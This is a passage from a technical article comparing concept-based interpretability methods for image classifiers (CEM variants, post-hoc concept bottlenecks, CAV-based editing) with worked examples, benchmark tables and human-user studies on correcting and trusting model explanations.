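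IntCEM is much less tolerant of wrong corrections than CEM. A handful of them sharply reduced its accuracy, especially when they were on the concepts it had recommended checking. This follows from its training, in which every correction was true. IntCEM suits settings where the person making corrections is reliable, but an ordinary CEM may be safer if that person is hurried or inexperienced.

### Photographs unlike the training data

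The test photographs in these experiments resembled the training photographs. Corrections may matter most when inputs differ from the training data, for example when a doctor can still read a noisy x-ray that confuses the model. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) showed that CEM responds badly to corrections on such inputs.

CEM computes both c⁺ and c⁻ from the photograph. If noise distorts the photograph, both vectors may be unlike any that the label predictor was trained on. Setting p to its true value then only selects one of the two distorted vectors. The paper calls this leakage poisoning, because the distortion reaches the label predictor by the same route as useful extra information.

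The researchers tested this with salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. Even after they corrected every concept, CEM was significantly less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. A scalar CBM corrected the same way was equally accurate on both, because replacing all its concept values removes everything that came from the photograph.

Two newer models are designed to combine CEM's accuracy on normal photographs with a scalar CBM's reliability on distorted ones. Both learn one vector for "present" and one for "absent" for each concept, and use the same two vectors for every photograph.

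In *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), when a person corrects a concept, the fixed vector for the concept's state completely replaces its embedding. The model normally computes the embedding from the photograph, as CEM does, but a training penalty pulls it towards that fixed vector. A larger penalty makes V-CEM behave more like a scalar CBM, and a penalty of zero makes it behave like CEM.

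The model in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, called MixCEM, instead adds a photograph-dependent part r⁺ to the fixed vector c̄⁺:

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺

It does the same for c⁻. H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probability, which is 1 when p is 0.5 and close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1. The photograph therefore contributes little when the concept prediction is uncertain. This relies on a finding that CEM's concept predictions are more uncertain on noisy photographs.

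A small example shows the difference. Suppose the fixed vector for white wings is (0.9, 0.25) and the label predictor's weights for a species are (2, 1). CEM's own c⁺ is (1.0, 0.2) for a clean photograph and (0.1, −1.5) for a noisy one. The model predicts p as 0.1 for the clean photograph and 0.4 for the noisy one, and a person corrects both to 1. If MixCEM's full vectors, before scaling, match CEM's, the concept then adds these amounts to the species' score:

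| Model | Clean photograph | Noisy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.20 | −1.30 |
| V-CEM | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| MixCEM | 2.13 | 1.95 |

In CEM, the corrected concept now makes the right species less likely. V-CEM gives the same result for both photographs, and MixCEM keeps some detail from the clean photograph while blocking most of the distortion.

However, MixCEM's protection depends on the model being uncertain. If it had confidently predicted p as 0.01 for the noisy photograph, the distorted part would have passed through at 92% strength and the concept would have added −1.03. Networks can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar images, so the researchers adjust the probabilities after training to better reflect the model's uncertainty. They also randomly remove photograph-dependent parts during training so the label predictor learns to predict labels without them.

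V-CEM matched or came close to CEM on normal data. It scored 64.5% on a face task, the same as CEM, and 73.1% on adding handwritten digits, compared with CEM's 69.8%. When De Santis and colleagues added noise and corrected wrongly predicted concepts, CEM barely improved, while V-CEM responded about as well as scalar CBMs. They tested only random noise and acknowledge that other kinds of change need testing.

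V-CEM's solution also loses useful information when concepts are missing. If a person corrects every concept, V-CEM gives the label predictor the same input for any two photographs with the same concept labels, so a cat and a dog that both have fur and a tail become indistinguishable again. MixCEM can keep the information that separates them, but it may let some distortion through.

MixCEM's tests covered more kinds of change, including blurring, lower resolution, and moving from handwritten digits to digits in real-world photographs. The largest gains came on a task with 50 animal classes and only a tenth of the usual concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that, on noisy photographs with corrected concepts, MixCEM's accuracy was up to about 48% higher than CEM's and 41% higher than IntCEM's. MixCEM was also usually at least about as accurate as the best guess from the corrected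 concepts alone, which is a sensible minimum standard. It fell short of this standard on CIFAR-10, a set of images of everyday objects, and briefly on the faces.

They also trained models on bird photographs in which the background indicated the species, then tested them on photographs without that clue. When the concept set was incomplete and every concept was corrected, MixCEM was more than ten percentage points more accurate than IntCEM.

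Before any corrections, however, MixCEM is still vulnerable to noise. On the bird dataset with a quarter of its concepts, its accuracy fell from 74.5% on clean photographs to 29.7% when noise affected 5% of the pixels, while CEM's fell to 24.1%. Corrections then have to recover most of the lost accuracy, and with an incomplete concept set they did not always bring MixCEM back to its accuracy on clean photographs. A person also can't correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable.

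MixCEM's training loss also includes the task error when the label predictor receives only the fixed vectors, selected by the true concept labels. This term resembles the full-intervention loss described earlier and seems to matter a great deal. With it, RandInt helped MixCEM much less than it helps CEM, and MixCEM responded well to corrections even without a penalty for concept errors.

### Building a bottleneck from CAVs

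TCAV produces a score for a class, and changing that score would not change the network. More generally, Koh and colleagues point out that even if a weighted sum of activations predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this difficulty by leaving the activations alone and replacing the part of the network that uses them. Their method has three steps:

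1. Find a CAV for each concept at a late layer of the trained network.
2. Project each photograph's activations a onto each CAV v, which gives one number per concept, a · v / ‖v‖².
3. Train a new linear predictor to name the class from these numbers, with a penalty that favours small weights and sets many of them to zero.

In the example from the first section, a photograph had activations (2, 0, 1) and the direction for black wings was (0.6, 0, 0.8). The direction has length 1, so the concept's value is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If the new predictor's weight for black wings is 1.5 in the class "raven", the concept adds 3 to the raven score.

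With this method, the prediction passes through the concepts, which it did not in TCAV's original use of a CAV. The method keeps TCAV's practical advantage that the concept examples can come from a different dataset. The researchers used 50 pairs of images per concept, while a CBM needed about 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy on the bird images. If no examples are available, a model trained on both images and text can turn a written description such as "stripes" into a direction, though this works less well for specialised medical concepts.

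The original network usually performed better than its post-hoc version. The figures below are accuracies, except for the two skin-lesion tasks, which use AUC:

| Task | Original network | Post-hoc CBM | Post-hoc CBM with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Birds | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
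| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the plain version as comparable to the original on everything except CIFAR-100. That is fair for the bird dataset and for HAM10000, where eight medical concepts were enough, but generous for CIFAR-10 and ISIC, where the plain version scored 11 and 8.5 points lower.

### Changing a concept's weight for every input

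Post-hoc CBMs are attractive mainly because people can edit them. Correcting a concept in a CBM or CEM changes the answer for one photograph, and the model may make the same mistake on the next. In a post-hoc CBM, if users find that a melanoma classifier relies on rulers, they can set the weight for "ruler" to zero, which changes the result for every photograph that contains one. The doctor in the eye-disease experiment wanted to make a similar change with HMA. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a user study in which such edits significantly improved performance without retraining or data from the setting where the model would be used.

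To make a correction, the birdwatcher only needs to see that the wings are white, but someone editing the model has to know whether white wings should count as evidence at all.

The edit's effect also depends on the quality of the CAV. In the earlier example of entangled concepts, the CAV for "red" pointed partly towards triangles, so setting the weight for "red" to zero would also remove some of the model's evidence about triangles. If the CAV for another concept pointed partly towards red, some of the model's reliance on red would remain.

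The residual version makes editing less certain. After training the concept predictor, the researchers freeze it and fit a second linear predictor to all the activations, which adds whatever the concepts missed. For one class, with concept weights wᵢ, unit-length CAVs vᵢ and residual weights r, the score is

(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + r) · a + constant

This is a single weighted sum of the activations, like the last layer of an ordinary network. The same total could split between the concepts and the residual in many ways, and the order of training determines the split. Setting the weight for "ruler" to zero leaves r unchanged, and r may still contain evidence from rulers. Refitting the residual on the old data can then restore everything the edit removed.

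Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly changed predictions that were wrong, which suggests that this problem was limited in their tests. They acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Rocchi and colleagues note that a residual keeps the original accuracy but makes the model less faithful to the bottleneck, the same trade-off as in a hybrid CBM.

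*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* also compared post-hoc CBMs with CEM, which makes it one of the more direct tests of CAVs against concept embeddings. These are the percentages of correct answers on normal photographs:

| Task | Post-hoc CBM | With residual | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, all concepts | 69.0 | 71.8 | 76.7 |
| Birds, a quarter of the concepts | 48.9 | 70.7 | 74.4 |
| Animals, all concepts | 90.3 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
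| Animals, a tenth of the concepts | 75.8 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| Faces | 17.2 | 15.4 | 34.9 |

The difference in concept predictions was larger. On the birds with all concepts, the post-hoc CBM had an average concept AUC of 63%, compared with 90% for CEM and 50% for guessing, so a person would have far more to correct in the post-hoc model. The comparison favours CEM in one respect, because CEM can reshape its image network around the concepts, while a post-hoc CBM has to work with what an existing network learned. But users face the same choice in practice. CEM will probably give them better concepts if they can train a new model with concept labels, but they can't use it if they have to keep an existing network.

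### Editing activations directly

A post-hoc CBM still replaces the end of the network. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) presents a way to correct concepts while keeping the whole original network. The method needs only a small validation set with concept labels to train a probe, a small model that predicts concepts from the network's activations. To correct a concept, it finds new activations that stay close to the old ones but make the probe predict the right value. The rest of the network then computes a new answer from them.

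With a linear probe, the smallest such change is a step along the probe's normal vector, which is a CAV. For the earlier photograph, with activations (2, 0, 1), the classifier with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) and constant −1 outputs 1, meaning "black wings". Changing the output to −1 requires moving the activations two units backwards along the CAV, to (0.8, 0, −0.6). This lowers the raven score, 2a₁ − a₂ + 0.5a₃, from 4.5 to 1.3.

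This gives a practical answer to Koh and colleagues' question about how to modify the activations, but it doesn't guarantee that only the intended concept changes. If the direction for black wings also points towards black tails, the step changes both. The step may also produce activations that no photograph would.

Laguna and colleagues therefore also fine-tune the network itself. They define intervenability as a measure of how effective concept corrections are, and train the network to increase it. On chest x-rays, their fine-tuned networks were more intervenable than CBMs, which shows that people can effectively correct a model that didn't start as a bottleneck. The method also worked when a model trained on images and text supplied the concept labels. The main comparison is with CBMs, so it doesn't show whether the method would outperform CEM or IntCEM, which respond better than scalar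 CBMs when concepts are missing.

Researchers steer language models in a similar way, by adding a multiple of a concept direction to the activations while the model generates text. The aim is usually to make the text express more or less of a concept, such as politeness. There is no true value to restore, so the user has to choose a strength that visibly changes the text without making it incoherent, as strong steering can. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, scored steered text on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that changed activations. Difference-of-means directions, the simplest kind of CAV, were among the best at detecting concepts but much less effective at steering.

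## What the explanations tell people and whether they are faithful

A person has to understand what a model's explanation means before correcting the model. TCAV and CEM give different kinds of information, and neither fully explains why a model gave a particular answer.

### Two explanations of one photograph

Suppose a birdwatcher photographs an ivory gull, which is an all-white seabird, and both an ordinary network and a CEM identify it correctly. For the ordinary network, TCAV gives "white wings" a score of 0.9 for the class "ivory gull". The CEM outputs a probability for each concept, including 0.95 for "white wings", 0.60 for "hooked beak" and 0.05 for "black crown".

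The TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step along the "white wings" CAV raised the ivory gull score for 90% of the ivory gull photographs in the test. It doesn't show whether the network detected white wings in the birdwatcher's photograph, or whether they caused the answer. Even a photograph of a crow can have a positive sensitivity, because a step towards white wings may slightly raise its very low ivory gull score. As Wenkmann and Garreau showed, a new set of random photographs could also change the TCAV score.

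The CEM's list does describe this photograph, but it doesn't rank the concepts by importance. A probability of 0.95 means that the model is confident about white wings, not that they had a large effect on the answer. The effect also depends on the rate w · (c⁺ − c⁻), explained earlier. With the rates below, chosen for illustration, the order of importance is the reverse of the order of probabilities:

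| Concept | Displayed probability | Rate for "ivory gull" | Change in score if a person reverses the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wings | 0.95 | 0.4 | −0.38 |
| Hooked beak | 0.60 | 2.4 | −1.44 |
| Black crown | 0.05 | −3.0 | −2.85 |

The list that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present as the model's explanation is also incomplete, because the label predictor receives the concept vectors, including any information leaked into them.

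Here is what the birdwatcher could learn from each explanation:

| Question | TCAV score | CEM's list |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model detect white wings in this photograph? | No answer | Yes, with a probability of 0.95 |
| Does a step towards "white wings" usually raise the ivory gull score? | Yes, at the tested layer | No answer, unless someone averages the rates over many photographs |
| Which concept affected this answer most? | No answer | No answer, unless someone calculates the rates |
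| What would the model answer if a person set "white wings" to absent? | No answer | The person can try it |
| Would a real gull with darker wings get a different name? | No answer | No answer |

### What the original papers tested

Although TCAV is meant for non-experts, Kim and colleagues' only experiment with people tested saliency maps. Fifty online workers each completed six tasks about the networks from the caption experiment. In each task, a worker saw four pictures with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

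The workers identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is good evidence that the two kinds of saliency map in the test misled people, but the workers never saw a TCAV score, so the test doesn't show that people understand TCAV.

The CEM paper includes no user study. It measures "user trust" by a model's accuracy after simulated concept interventions. This accuracy may indicate whether the model deserves trust, but it doesn't show whether people trust the model or have good reasons to.

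### How many concepts people can handle

*Concept Embedding Models* used 112 concepts for birds, and a person may struggle to check that many. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* tested shorter lists on 125 online workers. Each worker saw ten photographs. Workers in three of the four groups marked which concepts were present, and software used those marks to calculate a score for each of four possible classes. The fourth group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

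| Explanation | Share of present concepts that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Accuracy in predicting the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the class that scored highest given the person's marks matched the network's answer. Concepts had little or no advantage over examples. The standard deviation was 24 percentage points for 8 concepts and 30 for examples, so with about 30 people in each group, a gap of 4.8 points could easily be due to chance.

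When the workers were asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. These explanations were weighted sums of concepts, as in a scalar CBM with a linear label predictor, and not TCAV scores or CEM's lists. A CEM also predicts the concept values itself, so its users don't have to recognise every concept from scratch. To find the model's mistakes, though, they still have to recognise concepts, which became harder as the lists grew.

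### People working with a concept bottleneck model

More recent studies let people use a CBM while making decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people could change a CBM's concept values with sliders. In the first of two studies, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that diagnosed 70% of them correctly. The seven who changed concept values were right 78.6% of the time, and the other five were right 78.0% of the time.

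Doctors agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they left an image's concepts alone, which was more often than its accuracy justified. When they changed concepts, they agreed with its original diagnosis only 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped people trust the model about as much as its accuracy justified. But doctors may be more likely to change concepts when they already doubt a diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

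In the second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Showing them the concepts, such as the total value of their cards, raised their accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The overall improvement was barely statistically significant. Changing the concepts increased people's agreement with the model but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

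People's changes mostly failed to make the model itself more accurate, except with the weaker blackjack model. Simulated corrections worked much better in earlier papers, but the simulations always supplied true values. Furby and colleagues classified 160 of the 243 changes in the blackjack study as exploration, meaning that people were trying values to see how the model responded.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran much larger studies, with 705 people in total. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow. The models used only six concepts, and the researchers chose the examples so that each model was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often people were right:

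| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help from a model | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the model's answer. Concepts did help people resist some of the model's mistakes. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

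The evidence that the ability to change concepts is especially valuable is weaker than Bogani and colleagues suggest. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Leaving them out raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer, a difference that is barely statistically significant. The remaining people may have scored higher because they were more careful. The researchers reply that leaving out the same kind of people made no difference for emails, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

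People also missed many of the model's errors. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones, although the researchers had chosen photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible. Simulated experiments that correct every concept therefore show how well a model could perform with an ideal user. People who could change concepts did not trust the model more overall, and those who did change them were less likely to say that the model could outperform a novice.

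### People who are unsure

An expert may not know the true value of a concept, for example because a bird's tail is out of view. When correcting a CEM, the expert can express that uncertainty by setting p to any value between 0 and 1. In the earlier white-wing example, setting p to 1 made the concept contribute 2.2 to the species' score. A birdwatcher who is 70% sure could set p to 0.7, and the contribution would be −0.2 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 1.48.

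In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested how models respond to such values. They asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each. For each of 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour, people gave a probability for every option they considered plausible, which produced 4,984 sets of probabilities. Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, but on average people set low probabilities too low and high ones too high.

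The researchers then used these answers as corrections. CEM handled them poorly, and some turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels helped but did not solve the problem. In simulations on handwritten digits, too much uncertainty in the training labels also made corrections less effective.

An earlier set of labels for the same dataset recorded people's confidence only as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues found that their choice of number to represent "probably" could greatly change how well corrections worked. Software that asks for corrections should therefore let people give probabilities directly, although this takes them longer.

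None of these studies compared CEM with TCAV or showed participants a TCAV score or a CEM's explanation. Collins and colleagues came closest by giving people's answers to a CEM, but the participants did not work with the model. Furby and colleagues write that their CBM findings also apply to CEMs. That is plausible for how people read a list of concepts, since CBM and CEM lists look the same. It is less certain for corrections, because they can affect a CEM and a scalar CBM differently.

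### Recomputing a model's output from its explanation

An explanation can help people and still misrepresent the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model computes its answer. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja test faithfulness by recomputing the model's output from the explanation alone, using a formula they call a surrogate.

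*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) covers methods that discover concepts without labels by searching a network's activations for useful directions. The explanation consists of these directions and how important each one is to each class. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues point out in the paper that people still have to name the concepts these methods find.

Kumar and Ahuja's measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), applies to a network's final layer. For each class, the surrogate multiplies the amount of each concept in the activations by the concept's importance, then adds the results. In the raven example from the first section, the photograph's activations were (2, 0, 1), the weights were (2, −1, 0.5), and the raven score was 4.5. The direction for black wings, (0.6, 0, 0.8), gives an amount of 2. If the concept's importance is the dot product of this direction and the weights,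 1.6, the surrogate's score is 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, which is 1.3 below the network's score.

A second direction, (0.8, 0, −0.6), has an amount of 1 and an importance of 1.3, which makes up the difference. The explanation is now faithful for this photograph, but the second direction may not match any concept people can name.

SURF compares the surrogate with the network across all classes using two measures. The first is the average error in the class scores. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences in the class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the second measure is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.2.

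The surrogate is deliberately simple because people have to get from the concepts to the answer in their heads. If that step requires a complicated network, the concepts alone explain little. Kumar and Ahuja also reject tests that delete a concept and measure the loss of accuracy, because the deletion may produce activations the network would never normally compute.

A test of the SURF measure used three explanations whose relative quality was known in advance. One copied the network's final layer exactly, another had random importances, and the third had random importances and directions. SURF ranked them correctly, with probability errors of 0, 0.862 and 0.883. An older measure gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score because it ignores importances. Another, based on the completeness score that Yeh and colleagues recommend, matched the network's top class for 9% of images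 with the exact explanation and 98% with the fully random one.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven concept-discovery methods, with five concepts per class, and concluded that none was faithful. On photographs of everyday objects, the best method, a sparse autoencoder, had a probability error of 0.195. HU-MCD chose the same top class as the network for 99.7% of images but had an error of 0.384. An explanation can therefore match a network's top answers but get the class probabilities wrong. Only two of the methods improved steadily with more concepts.

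### What the faithfulness test means for TCAV and CEM

Kumar and Ahuja tested neither TCAV nor CEM, so their results don't show that either is unfaithful. But their approach helps show what is missing from each method's explanations.

A user can't recompute a class score from TCAV scores, because each gives only the share of sensitivities that are positive. At the last hidden layer, a user could apply the surrogate to CAVs, as in the raven example, but would count the same evidence twice if two CAVs were similar. If "black tail" had the same CAV as "black wings", each would contribute 3.2, for a total of 6.4, although the raven score is only 4.5. So a user can't conclude from several high TCAV scores that those concepts together account for a prediction.

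Networks also may not have learned the concepts that people use to explain them. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* argues that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. In its tests, linear classifiers on an image network's activations recognised most bird concepts much less well than a trained network recognised the species. Median precision, adjusted for how common each label is, was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. However, this comparison favours the species, because the network that recognised them had been trained to do so.

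The list of probabilities that a CEM displays needs a faithfulness check, although Kumar and Ahuja leave out CBMs and write that models with built-in explanations don't need one. Their claim is true of a scalar CBM with a linear label predictor if the user sees every concept value and weight. With a CEM, however, two photographs could have identical lists but ivory gull scores of 3.4 and 1.0. Any surrogate that uses only the list must give both the same score, so its average absolute error on the two will be at least 1.2.

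A CEM with a linear label predictor could instead display each concept's contribution, w · ĉ. These contributions and a constant add up to the class score, so a surrogate that used them would make no error. But part of the contribution labelled "white wings" could still come from leaked information about the species. SURF can't detect this, because it checks whether the numbers in an explanation produce the model's output, not whether they are labelled correctly.

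### Practical requirements

For many users, the choice between the methods will depend on what data and access they have:

| | TCAV | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | A set of examples for each concept, plus comparison examples | Labels for every concept across the training data |
| Retraining | None, apart from a small classifier for each concept | Requires training a new model |
| Access to gradients | Needed to calculate the scores | Needed for training, but not for reading or correcting the concepts |
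| Concepts added later | Yes, with new examples | Only with new labels and more training |
| Scope of explanation | A whole class | One input |
| Support for correction | None from the score itself, though other methods use CAVs to edit models | A person can correct any labelled concept |

Someone who can only send inputs to a company's model and see its outputs can't use either method. TCAV requires access to the network's activations and gradients, and CEM requires the developer to have built the model around concepts.

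For the bird dataset, CEM needs 22,400 independent labels, one for each of 112 concepts in each of 200 species. The dataset's 11,788 photographs have about 1.3 million concept labels in total, but every bird of a species has the same ones. An ornithologist could in principle supply the independent labels from a field guide. TCAV would need 3,360 example pictures for the same concepts, assuming that 30 pictures per concept were enough. The difference in effort between the two methods is therefore much smaller than it would be if all 1.3 million labels had to be made separately.

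Crowdworkers labelled the dataset's photographs individually rather than by species, making about 330,000 judgements, one for each photograph and group of concepts. Giving every photograph in a class the same labels works only when concepts rarely vary within the class, so each photograph in the face dataset needs its own labels.

Labels shared across a species are also wrong for some photographs. Bogani and colleagues note that a bird photographed from behind may be labeled "striped breast" although its breast isn't visible, so they checked their own test photographs by hand. A CEM trained on such labels may learn to predict a striped breast from the rest of the bird. If a user sees no stripes and sets the concept to absent, this changes a value that the label predictor has learned to associate with that species, and could turn a right answer into a wrong one.
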